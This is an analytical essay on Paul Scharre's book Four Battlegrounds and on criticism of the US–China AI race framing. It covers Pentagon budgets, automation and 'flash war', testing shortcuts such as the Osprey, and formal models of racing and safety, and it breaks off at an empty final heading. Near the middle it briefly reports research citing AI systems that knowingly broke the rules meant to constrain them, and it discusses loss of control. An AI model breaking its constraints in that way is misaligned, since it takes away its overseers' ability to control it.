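# Paul Scharre's Four Battlegrounds and the criticism of the US–China AI race framing

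## What Scharre argues about racing and accidents

*Four Battlegrounds* (2023), by the American defence analyst Paul Scharre, is about the competition to develop and use artificial intelligence, above all between the United States and China. Scharre holds that AI will shift the balance of power between states and that democracies need to stay ahead in it. Critics of this outlook, many of them in AI safety and arms control, object to describing AI development as a contest between countries that one of them can win. They say this race framing helps produce the rivalry and haste it describes. Scharre is hard to place in this dispute because, in essays before the book, he warned much as the critics do that the belief in a race could lead governments to field unsafe systems.

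Scharre served in Iraq and Afghanistan as an Army Ranger and later led the Pentagon team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed him on its podcast in October 2025. He is now executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

### The case for leading

Scharre treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, and expects it to redistribute power much as industrialisation did. In a March 2023 Council on Foreign Relations interview, *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, he pointed to Britain and Germany, which industrialised early and pulled ahead of Russia first in wealth and then in arms. He told Iyengar (2023), for *Who's Winning the AI Race?*, that the Industrial Revolution was in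 many ways the more helpful comparison. The analogy bears on the race framing because industrialisation had leaders and laggards but no finishing line.

Scharre argues that four things decide who leads in AI: data, computing hardware, talent and institutions. He largely rejects China's most commonly cited advantage, data, because the reach of a country's companies matters more than the size of its population, and data gathered for one purpose is seldom useful for another. Hardware favours the United States because it, Japan and the Netherlands together control about 90% of the market for chip-making equipment. Talent also favours the United States, since many of China's best computer scientists go there to study and then stay. It is harder to tell which country has the advantage in institutions, the organisations that turn the other three into working applications. Scharre illustrates their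 importance with the aeroplane. Americans invented it, but this gave them no meaningful advantage by the Second World War, and Britain fell behind in carrier aviation because of quarrels within its armed forces, even though it had the same technology.

Scharre sees political as well as military stakes. He writes that democracies risk "a creeping tide of techno-authoritarianism" if they do not lead together and shape the rules for AI (p. 7, quoted in Siddarth's 2023 review of the book, *Reimagining Democracy's Defense*). He means the surveillance that China practises at home and sells abroad. In the CFR interview, he says that 80 countries have bought Chinese policing and surveillance technology, and that some also copy the laws that go with it. He argues that leading in the technology helps a country set global norms for its use.

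### Why Scharre denies that there is an arms race

Two years before the book, Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that countries were competing over military AI but were not in an arms race. He used political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires two or more states to increase their military spending at abnormal rates at the same time. The pressure of their rivalry, rather than domestic causes, must drive the increases. The states must also be roughly comparable in capability, and their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10% and can reach 20 or 25%.

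Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions about rivalry and comparable strength, but he thought they did not meet the one about spending. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of a budget of more than $700 billion.

The 0.7% figure does not directly test Wallace's threshold, which concerns growth in a country's whole military budget, because it measures one technology's share of one country's budget in one year. Still, a share that small makes it implausible that AI was driving an abnormal rise, which is all Scharre needed to show in 2021. The figure would be much weaker evidence if AI's share or total budgets were rising steeply.

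Both have now happened in the Pentagon's budget requests. In April 2026 it requested $1,450 billion for fiscal year 2027. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) assigns $102.5 billion of this to autonomy and AI: $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them, $46 billion for computing infrastructure and $2.9 billion for smaller AI programmes. That is 7% of the total, ten times the share in 2020.

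The comparison somewhat overstates the increase. Bloomberg Government counted research and development, while the drone money covers several years and includes leased logistics sites, container platforms and $14.4 billion for stopping hostile drones. The AI lines alone total $48.9 billion, or 3.4%. This is still about five times the old share, though MeriTalk, a government technology news site, describes the infrastructure money as a multi-year effort too. An official quoted by Joint Base San Antonio called the overall budget request a 42% increase, far above the top of Wallace's range.

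Congress, however, has not agreed to most of it. The whole $102.5 billion is in a $350 billion portion that the administration wanted to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by simple majority. Senate appropriators were already doubtful by June 2026 (Novelly, 2026, *'A terrible risk'*). That month the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, spoke of giving up some expensive traditional weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones if the bill failed (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). In October the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was still asking for $50 billion through reconciliation (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). The Senate's draft lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, according to the Senate Appropriations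 Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*.

Without the reconciliation money, overall growth is also smaller. If the 42% refers to the department's own total, the starting point was about $1,020 billion, and the remaining $1,100 billion would be a rise of roughly 8% before inflation. After inflation, that is probably close to what Wallace regarded as normal. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls its total the largest annual discretionary sum for defence in US history in real terms, but also puts it at only 3.22% of GDP, well below the Cold War average.

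Scharre's spending argument was therefore sound for 2020 but no longer describes what the Pentagon wants, though it may still describe what Congress will fund. An American budget alone cannot meet Wallace's test, which requires a second state doing the same. Some of the American increase also has domestic motives. The request includes $113.1 billion for the industrial base, which the department links to reviving American industry, and $36 billion mostly for barracks and other facilities. But the department also justifies one group of AI projects by the need "to stay ahead of our adversaries".

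Scharre prefers to call the situation a security dilemma, a term that does not depend on budget shares. He follows Robert Jervis, who used it to mean that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Another scholar, Charles Glaser, asked why that should be bad, since making a rival less secure may deter it. The harm comes from how the rival responds, because both sides may arm and end up where they started, only poorer, or they may change the character of war in a way that harms both. Scharre's historical example is poison gas in the First World War. Fear of French work on gas helped spur Germany's interest, and gas increased suffering on both sides without giving either much military advantage. He sees two ways AI could follow this pattern.

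### Automation and the speed of war

Scharre has written longest about the danger that automation makes war too fast for people to control. In 2021 he thought that, with the technology of the time, people and machines together made better decisions than either alone, so a military that cared only about the quality of its decisions would keep people involved. But machines are faster. Once one side automates to react sooner, an opponent who waits for human approval is exposed, and so automates too. Neither gains an advantage, and both have less control over what their forces do. Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines decide badly but faster.

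Scharre uses financial markets as a model of how this might go wrong. Trading programs act within milliseconds, and their interactions have contributed to flash crashes, in which prices move sharply before anyone can intervene. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too quickly, but war has no such regulator. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that he fears a "flash war", in which automated forces escalate faster than leaders can follow, and leaders then struggle to end the war because their own forces act faster than they can make decisions.

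How near this is is a matter of judgement. Warships have had automatic modes for shooting down incoming missiles since at least the 1980s, but militaries have seldom used them in combat, and in 2025 Scharre expected such machine control to take several decades to spread across a whole front. The market analogy is also loose, because trading firms compete at full speed every day while armies mostly do not fight. Commanders also have strong reasons to want forces that obey them, as Scharre points out. The analogy is most useful for showing that participants who each behave sensibly can build a system none of them controls.

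In Scharre's view, people add the ability to step outside the situation. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction because he reasoned that the system was new and that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for 80,000 Hours, suggested that modern language models could weigh such context too, but Scharre is less sure. He said that a person can make sense of an order to defend yourself without starting a war, and that perhaps AI systems will as well, but that he is "a little bit conservative" about this.

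### The race to the bottom on safety

The other danger arises before any fighting, in the rush to field a system. Scharre calls it a race to the bottom on safety, in which rivals cut testing and safeguards to be first. In 2019 he gave the hypothetical example of a government building an AI system that can break into an adversary's networks undetected. The government believes the adversary is working on something similar, so it cuts testing short and deploys early. That belief is enough to cause the rush, even if the adversary is far from success or not trying very hard, which is why Scharre worries about what officials say in public.

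Scharre argues that AI makes the shortcut more dangerous because systems that learn from data can fail abruptly outside the conditions of their training. He told CFR about a test in which engineers spent a week training a system to detect Marines walking about, then challenged the Marines to reach the robot undetected from 300 metres away. All of them succeeded. Two somersaulted the whole way, one hid under a cardboard box, and another walked up covered in fir branches. That system was far narrower than the general-purpose models of 2026, but the same difficulty remains, because an enemy chooses its behaviour to defeat the system and no test can cover every choice.

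The remedy is what the military calls test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the checks it makes before fielding a system. In 2019 the research organisation RAND found the Pentagon's methods "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". Scharre thinks soldiers do care about this, because they want weapons that work, and military specifications are often stricter than commercial ones. But armed forces also tolerate accidents to a degree that few civilian employers would. Accidents accounted for nearly 32% of deaths among US service members from 2006 to 2020, more than 5,000 people.

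Scharre's main example of haste is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors that let it take off like a helicopter and cruise like an aeroplane. Four Ospreys crashed during development, killing 30 service members, but the Pentagon continued with the aircraft. One known hazard was vortex ring state, in which a rotor descends into its own disturbed air and loses lift. The programme had planned 103 tests of this hazard but flew 33 because of what the Government Accountability Office called "schedule pressures". In April 2000, an Osprey entered vortex ring state and crashed, killing 19. The programme manager later said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the testing.

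The Osprey is strong evidence for Scharre's argument that haste can undermine testing. A large, experienced military skipped most of the tests for a hazard it had already identified, and that hazard then killed people. The case is weaker evidence about rivalry, because the pressure came from a domestic funding deadline and Scharre cites no foreign tiltrotor that the programme was trying to beat. It does not show whether competition with China would cause more haste than budgets already do. It is also a single case, picked because it ended badly, so it cannot show how often shortened testing leads to disaster.

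The Osprey comparison understates the danger of AI accidents in some ways and overstates it in others. The Osprey's engineers could name the hazard and count the missing tests, whereas the developers of a learning system may not know what to test for. An aircraft that fails usually kills those aboard, but an autonomous weapon that fires by mistake in a crisis may look like an attack to the other side, and every copy would share any flaw in its software. However, developers can test AI extensively in simulation at little risk to anyone, which test pilots in 2000 could not do for a falling aircraft.

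Scharre argues that militaries can skip tests that would reveal faults even when their procurement is slow. His example is the F-35 fighter, which took 25 years from first concept to operational deployment yet went into production before its first test flight.

### From *Killer Apps* to the book

Scharre's emphasis does change between texts. In *Killer Apps* (2019), a *Foreign Affairs* essay, he argued that the real danger for each country was that governments, believing themselves to be in a race, would all "rush to deploy unsafe AI systems", not that the country would fall behind in AI. He asked officials to tone down talk of an arms race because it could easily become self-fulfilling. The 2021 article similarly advises states to avoid claims of an "AI arms race" because these may encourage others to take shortcuts. It also criticises Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition,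 for stressing speed above everything else.

By 2023, Scharre's emphasis had shifted to the risk of falling behind. *Four Battlegrounds* describes a "race" to lead in AI and to write the rules of the next century (p. 8). TIME quotes its warning that the United States "could cede military dominance in a critical new technology" to China if it moves too slowly. Scharre told CFR that the US would have to "move faster and be more effective than adversaries like China". In April 2023 he published *America Can Win the AI Race*, again in *Foreign Affairs*, although the essay's summary line advises Washington to approach Beijing carefully.

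Scharre continued to worry about accidents. He told TIME that he did not know why more people were not worried about the pace of AI, and listed accidents among his own concerns. WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023) quotes him as saying in June 2023 that it was "very possible" that countries would end up deploying "quite dangerous AI weapons". The 2025 interview is largely about such failures. He also takes a calmer view of competition there than the 2023 titles suggest. He says that getting a technology first, or even having the best version, matters less than working out how to use it. In his view, the largest barrier to automated war is adoption by the armed forces, because of their procurement rules and their attachment to roles such as the pilot's.

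Much of this is consistent. Scharre already said in the 2019 essay that whoever takes the lead in AI will gain economic and military advantages. In the 2021 article he allowed that countries may well be in a "technology race" across their economies, and illustrated it with the same figures on Europe's share of world manufacturing that open the 2023 essay. He denied that there was an arms race, and Siddarth notes that the book avoids that term. His calls for speed can also be reconciled with his warnings about haste, since a military could buy faster and still test in full. His complaints about slowness concern contracts and red tape, such as the start-up that had to make a compliance officer one of its first hires.

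In 2021, Scharre wrote that the United States should compete in AI but "shape the character of the competition" so that states at least keep the risks in mind. That means funding proper testing at home and telling other governments something about how it is done. It also means spending visibly on safety, since spending is more believable than a declaration, and looking for cooperative measures with rivals while accepting that Russia and China may not act in good faith. Better testing is worthwhile even if nobody reciprocates, because a weapon that works as intended is a military advantage.

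The policy is coherent, but the book's warnings about moving too slowly are hard to reconcile with Scharre's 2019 view that the perception of a race was a greater danger than falling behind. The shift matters more for him than for most authors because the mechanism he described depends on perception. An official in Beijing who reads that America must lead, move faster and win has little reason to notice that Scharre means a technology race and not an arms race. And if the contest is over adoption, the pressure to hurry falls on fielding, the stage when skipped tests cause harm.

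## Objections to the race framing, and the replies

### Criticism of the book

Divya Siddarth, who directs the Collective Intelligence Project, argues that rivals in an arms race innovate in reaction to each other, usually without better governance. Scharre avoids the term "arms race", but Siddarth thinks avoiding it "does little to mitigate this fact". Siddarth's larger complaint is that Scharre calls on democracies to "advance a positive agenda for AI governance" (p. 305) but does not supply one. Such an agenda would have to address the few companies that control the most advanced models, AI's effects on jobs, and how citizens could have a say. Siddarth also wants an international body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and thinks global risks will require coordination with China despite the competition.

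Scharre's own warnings about haste support Siddarth on the substance, but the "race" label may matter more than Siddarth allows. If governments cut testing because of what they believe about a rival, as Scharre argues, the words that shape those beliefs also affect testing. Siddarth is also a little too pessimistic about governance, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons during their arms race.

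A May 2023 review on the Bayesian Investor blog is much harsher. The reviewer calls the book thoughtful and competently written, and concedes that Scharre denies there is an arms race, but accuses him of trying to steer the United States towards war with China. The reviewer estimates that about a quarter of the book lists ways China oppresses people, and accepts that most of this material is true, but thinks Scharre selected it to exaggerate the difference between the two countries. Thought Provokers' *Power in the Age of AI* likewise describes two of the book's eight parts as "largely anti-China".

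The criticism of Scharre's emphasis is fair, but the charge about war is weak, because the reviewer infers it from how much space Scharre gives to repression and cites no passage that recommends war. Siddarth lists his proposals as skilled immigration, chip subsidies, export controls, faster military contracts and common standards with allies. Beijing may well regard some of these as hostile, but they are measures for competing in peacetime. Scharre also points out that China regulates companies' collection of personal data more strictly than the United States does, which he would be unlikely to include if he were arguing for war.

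The reviewer also complains that Scharre treats AI as only a tool of war for the foreseeable future. This is wrong as stated, since the book also has chapters on surveillance. The better complaint is that Scharre would not extrapolate from recent progress. He wrote that, at least in the near future, "we needn't fear robots rising up to throw off their human overlords".

The reviewer was largely right on this point. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Also in November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified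 the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Robots have not rebelled against humans, but controlling AI systems is already a practical problem. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point to systems that knowingly broke the rules meant to constrain them.

Scharre was more accurate about how slowly institutions absorb technology. Rendall and colleagues cite his 2026 chapter, *The AGI Moment*, for the point that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. The reviewer made the opposite kind of mistake in 2023, seeing few signs that China could match American research on the most general systems, though Chinese developers have since come close.

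### Whether there is anything to win

Most critics of race talk in general are not writing about *Four Battlegrounds*, and some count Scharre as an ally because of his 2021 article. That article quotes one critic, Heather Roff, then at the University of Cambridge. It repeats Roff's view that the frame misrepresents the competition, and adds that AI is not a weapon. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) summarised Roff's own article as explaining why the arms race orientation is "not only fundamentally inaccurate, but potentially dangerous". The Bulletin's editors added that AI is many technologies, probably most of them not military.

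The claim that AI is many separate technologies has held up worst of the objections' premises. A general model such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can write software and also steer a simulated humanoid robot, as Artificial Analysis showed in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026). When one model can do so much, it makes more sense to ask which country has the best one.

It is still unclear what winning would mean. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) contrast AI with the space race, which ended when someone reached the Moon. They argue that a country could win a lasting victory in AI only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it into permanent submission, and that anyone who has this in mind should say so openly. Short of that, they consider a lead in AI valuable in the same way as a lead in any other important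 industry.

Arbel and Tokson's weakest premise is that no lead will compound. An AI system that could improve itself might pull further ahead every month. They reply that returns usually diminish and that hardware and electricity would become bottlenecks. The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). A month later, The News International reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

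Many critics in AI safety oppose a race because they accept that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could be decisive. Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States might lose, the contest might set off a war, or people might lose control of the AI, in which case no country wins. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish country. Companies and governments are rushing, but that does not show that the first to arrive will get a prize. This argument depends on how likely loss of control is, and experts disagree widely on that. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

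### How long a lead lasts

Arbel and Tokson also argue that knowledge spreads between competitors, so a leader who speeds up also speeds up its rivals. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about the method, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Companies also copy through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has documented three Chinese companies using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

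The size of the gap supports them. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put the lag of such models in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The leading American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so these figures probably understate their lead.

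A lead of a few months can still matter when progress is this fast. METR found that the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if the follower is six and a half months behind, the leader's model could handle tasks more than three times as long. METR's tasks are largely software, so this is only a rough guide to military value. American companies have led for years, but others soon match any particular ability they develop.

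Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades. They cite stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, both of which depend on manufacturing skill that is hard to copy. The lithography example complicates their argument because the best AI chips depend on that process, so a country that cannot keep its algorithms secret may still keep its advantage in hardware. They answer that o1 moved the contest towards algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate. But running AI for millions of users or for an army also takes many chips.

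Leaks can therefore support opposite policies. Hawks can treat them as a reason for better security and tighter export controls. Advocates of slowing down can point out that if China advances partly by copying, slower American progress would slow China too. The size of that effect is unclear. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters cited a US official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several.

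### Whether talk of a race creates one

Arbel and Tokson suggest that the race may be a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. In their view, talk of a race creates a security dilemma. It is hard to show that talk did this, because the two countries had other reasons for rivalry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears to 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Abiri (2025) recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that in 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies.

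Transformer offers one piece of direct evidence. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards. This is one anecdote, but it shows how American rhetoric could weaken the people in Beijing whom Washington would most want to succeed.

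Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, goes further and calls the race a "dangerous fiction". He and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China is not racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. China's main national programme, AI+, aims to spread applications through the economy and does not mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 refers only to exploring paths towards it. The government also has not concentrated the country's computing power in one project, which a serious state effort would need.

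There is good evidence of what Beijing has announced, but Abiri warns that its internal deliberations are opaque, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want AGI. Rendall and colleagues are more cautious, writing that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The objection also does little to weaken Scharre's argument, because he thinks the contest is over who puts AI to use, and AI+ is a national programme for doing that.

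Ó hÉigeartaigh and others also ask who benefits from talk of a race. In 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Such motives are a good reason to check companies' claims about China, but they do not make the claims false. Transformer accepts that some advocates of the race framing are sincere.

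### Race talk as a case against regulation

Abiri asks whether deregulation would help a country win an AI race, leaving aside whether there is one. Abiri rejects all three assumptions that the case for deregulation depends on: that a lead gained by dropping rules will last, that dropping them speeds up innovation, and that the extra speed adds more to national security than the lost oversight takes away.

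The short gap between Chinese and American models supports Abiri's argument that a lead is unlikely to last. The claim that regulation need not slow innovation is less secure, because much of the research behind it concerns environmental rules. A year's delay would hurt a carmaker less than an AI company with a three-month lead. China's 2023 rules on generative AI are a closer comparison. They dropped a proposed licensing requirement but kept algorithm filings and security assessments, and Chinese companies caught up anyway. But the rules cover services offered to the public, so they are weak evidence of how much testing a frontier model before release would slow a company. The security argument depends largely on which safeguard is meant. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, one of Abiri's examples, would hardly slow an AI company.

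Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) examine military systems in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that technologists use a supposed arms race to justify discarding risk thresholds, the levels of danger above which someone must act. They take as their model Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He also thought engineers should estimate risks and democratic institutions should decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West say AI companies now both estimate the risks and decide which to accept, and use terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" more loosely than safety engineers do.

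The history they cite weakens the link to race talk, however. Starr worked during a real nuclear arms race, and the United States still set strict thresholds. A race evidently does not force a country to abandon them, so the more important part of the argument is about who gets to decide. The argument also divides the critics. Khlaaf and Myers West regard warnings of human extinction as speculative and blame AI safety organisations, along with companies, for displacing older standards, while Rendall and colleagues see such warnings as the main reason not to race.

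### The case for competing

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 invokes the space race, but its argument doesn't depend on the AI race having a finishing line. It holds that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economically and militarily. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's. A country can be more or less successful at this for decades. Pointing out that the race has no finishing line is therefore a weaker reply than Arbel and Tokson's point that customers switch easily between AI models, so early market share may not last.

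Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more dramatic case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that AGI would be militarily decisive and that "the free world's very survival" was at stake, and called for a trillion dollars' worth of computing and energy infrastructure. He also argued that a comfortable lead would let the United States use some of it to work on safety at the critical moment. This is probably the hawks' best answer to the safety critics, because a country can't risk pausing when a rival is close behind. Its weakness is the size of the lead, since three months is very little time to solve a problem that researchers have worked on for years.

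The Trump administration was still using this language in 2026. In June, Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played a clip of the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, saying that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". The historian Hal Brands gives a fuller argument in a 2026 book on the geopolitics of AI. In his view, Cold War ideas about stability are a trap, and "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage", as quoted in Alnajar's review of the book.

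Another contributor to that book, Jacquelyn Schneider, uses experiments and war games to argue that fear is much less likely than anger or overconfidence to lead to a pre-emptive attack. Her argument counts against critics who expect a frightened, trailing power to strike first, but also against Brands, since a country sure of its advantage may become overconfident.

Supporters of competition disagree about selling chips to China. Tarun Chhabra, who leads national security policy at Anthropic, said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that hardware would be America's advantage for the next several years, and he therefore favours export controls. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls misguided, and Sacks would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than push China to make its own. Much of the disagreement is about AGI, because denying China chips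 for a few years makes most sense to people who think those years will be decisive.

### Where Scharre stands

Scharre agrees with the hawks that the United States should lead, but he has a less dramatic contest in mind. He told Rodriguez in 2025 that the two countries were in an "adoption competition". He firmly supports restricting chips, and Siddarth reports that he wants to keep China dependent on foreign ones through export controls agreed with allies. He does not propose slowing AI development in general, but he wants the military to test AI systems fully before fielding them. He would seek limited measures with Beijing against shared military risks, and he considers a complete ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic.

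Advocates of cooperation want to go further with China than Scharre does. Pascal and Hwang are the closest to him. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race* (2019), they call American leadership imperative but add that leading "does not mean winning", and they recommend official talks on nuclear command, military AI and safety. Peter Quaranto, writing for the Kroc Institute in 2026, notes that more than 120 countries support a treaty on autonomous weapons. The United States and other countries that have invested heavily in these weapons do not support one, so Quaranto suggests starting with voluntary national or bilateral steps.

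Daniel Kokotajlo is the best-known advocate of a negotiated slowdown. He and his colleagues wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, which predicted a US–China race but did not endorse one, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out. In *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), he argues for slowing down by agreement. The present gap is one reason agreement matters. A country three months ahead can pause alone for about three months before it risks losing its lead, or somewhat longer if its rival depends on copying. To pause for longer, it needs its rival to stop too and a way to check that the rival has stopped.

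| | Must the US lead? | Restrict chips to China? | Slow down? | Bargain with Beijing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawks | Yes, by as much as possible | Divided | No | Only from a position of strength |
| Scharre | Yes, with allies and mainly in adoption | Yes, with allies | No, but test fully | Yes, on limited military risks |
| Advocates of cooperation | Useful, but not at any cost | Often doubtful | Set a measured pace and keep safety rules | Yes, on safety, standards and military use |
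| Advocates of a negotiated slowdown | Less important than a joint limit | Depends on the deal | Yes, together | Essential |

Scharre's answers on chips and on bargaining are hard to reconcile, because he would keep China dependent on foreign hardware while asking it to cooperate on safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note in The Wire China that some American experts think export controls have already made it harder to work with China on AI governance. Controls give Washington something to trade only if it is willing to relax them in return for Chinese restraint, which would mean giving up part of the lead they protect.

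## Does racing reduce caution? Models, experiments and conduct

Critics of the race framing usually claim both that competition makes governments and companies less careful and that talk of a race makes them compete harder. Arbel and Tokson make the second claim when they call the race a self-fulfilling belief. Either claim could be true without the other. Rivals might cut corners even if nobody called their rivalry a race, and race talk might raise budgets without affecting tests. Formal models mostly address how competition affects caution, while survey experiments mostly address how race talk affects opinion. The conduct of governments and companies is relevant to both claims, but it is harder to interpret because an organisation that hurries usually has several reasons for doing so.

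### How competition reduces caution in a model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is given a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

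Suppose there are n teams and none knows how capable any team is, including itself. Let s be the teams' level of safety, e how much they dislike each other, and μ how much skill counts relative to taking risks. A team that gives up a little safety is more likely to win, which gains it s × e/μ per unit of safety given up. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which loses it 1/n per unit. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en), and teams choose complete safety if that figure is above 1. Teams are therefore less careful when there are more of them, when they dislike each other more, or when skill counts for less relative to taking risks.

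Knowledge changes the result. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the larger risks. If everyone knows everything, the strongest team always wins, but it is only as careful as its lead allows, and its safety equals that lead divided by e. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
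|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Less enmity never increases the danger. With five teams instead of two, the 0% in the top row becomes 60%. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger, and ignorance is the safest condition in every row. They discuss an exception to their conclusion, shown in the last row, where enmity is low and risk-taking counts for a lot. There, teams are safer knowing about each other than knowing only about themselves.

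The model doesn't include talk of a race, but it suggests how such talk could do harm. A leader who is 0.6 ahead with e = 1 chooses a safety level of 0.6. If officials persuade this leader that the rival is only 0.2 behind, safety falls to 0.2, although nothing about the rival has changed. Talk that increases hostility also lowers safety, by raising e.

How far this applies to real competitors depends on two assumptions. One is that a single winner takes the prize, which Arbel and Tokson dispute. The other is that giving up safety always makes a competitor faster. An army that skips tests may gain nothing by hurrying if it fields a weapon that does not work.

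### Whether a close race is more dangerous

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader is most careless when a known rival is close behind. That would favour the hawks' policy of building a large lead. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's preliminary draft *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) reaches a more complicated answer because its two competing states can also wait. In each period, a state either deploys a version of the technology or waits to understand it better. A more capable version is more likely to win the contest and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides. A state that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can deploy safely.

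Waiting is attractive to a state that expects to reach that level in time, but much less so to one that is somewhat behind, hates the thought of losing and already has a version that might work. Stafford and colleagues find that such a state will gamble, and that the risk can fall if it catches up. If it is so far behind that gambling is hopeless, it gives up, and the risk is often at its lowest. They compare this to a race in which the runner most tempted to take a short cut is behind the leader but still has a chance of winning.

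China is a few months behind the best American AI systems, so it looks more like the capable laggard than the hopeless one. In this model, export controls could make the contest safer if they pushed China far enough back, but more dangerous if they only frustrated it. The model can't be used to predict which would happen. In both this model and the older one, enmity raises the risk whenever it has any effect. The shared result is weaker evidence than it seems, because both models define enmity as how much a competitor minds losing.

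The draft also finds that safety research can backfire. In one example with low enmity, both states deploy their most capable versions at once if each attempt carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Above about 20%, both wait, and deploy only a safer version if the laggard catches up. Cutting the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. This complicates Scharre's advice to tell other governments how testing is done. However, Stafford and colleagues think safety improvements are more likely to help when enmity is high, because hostile states may deploy anyway.

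### When beliefs decide

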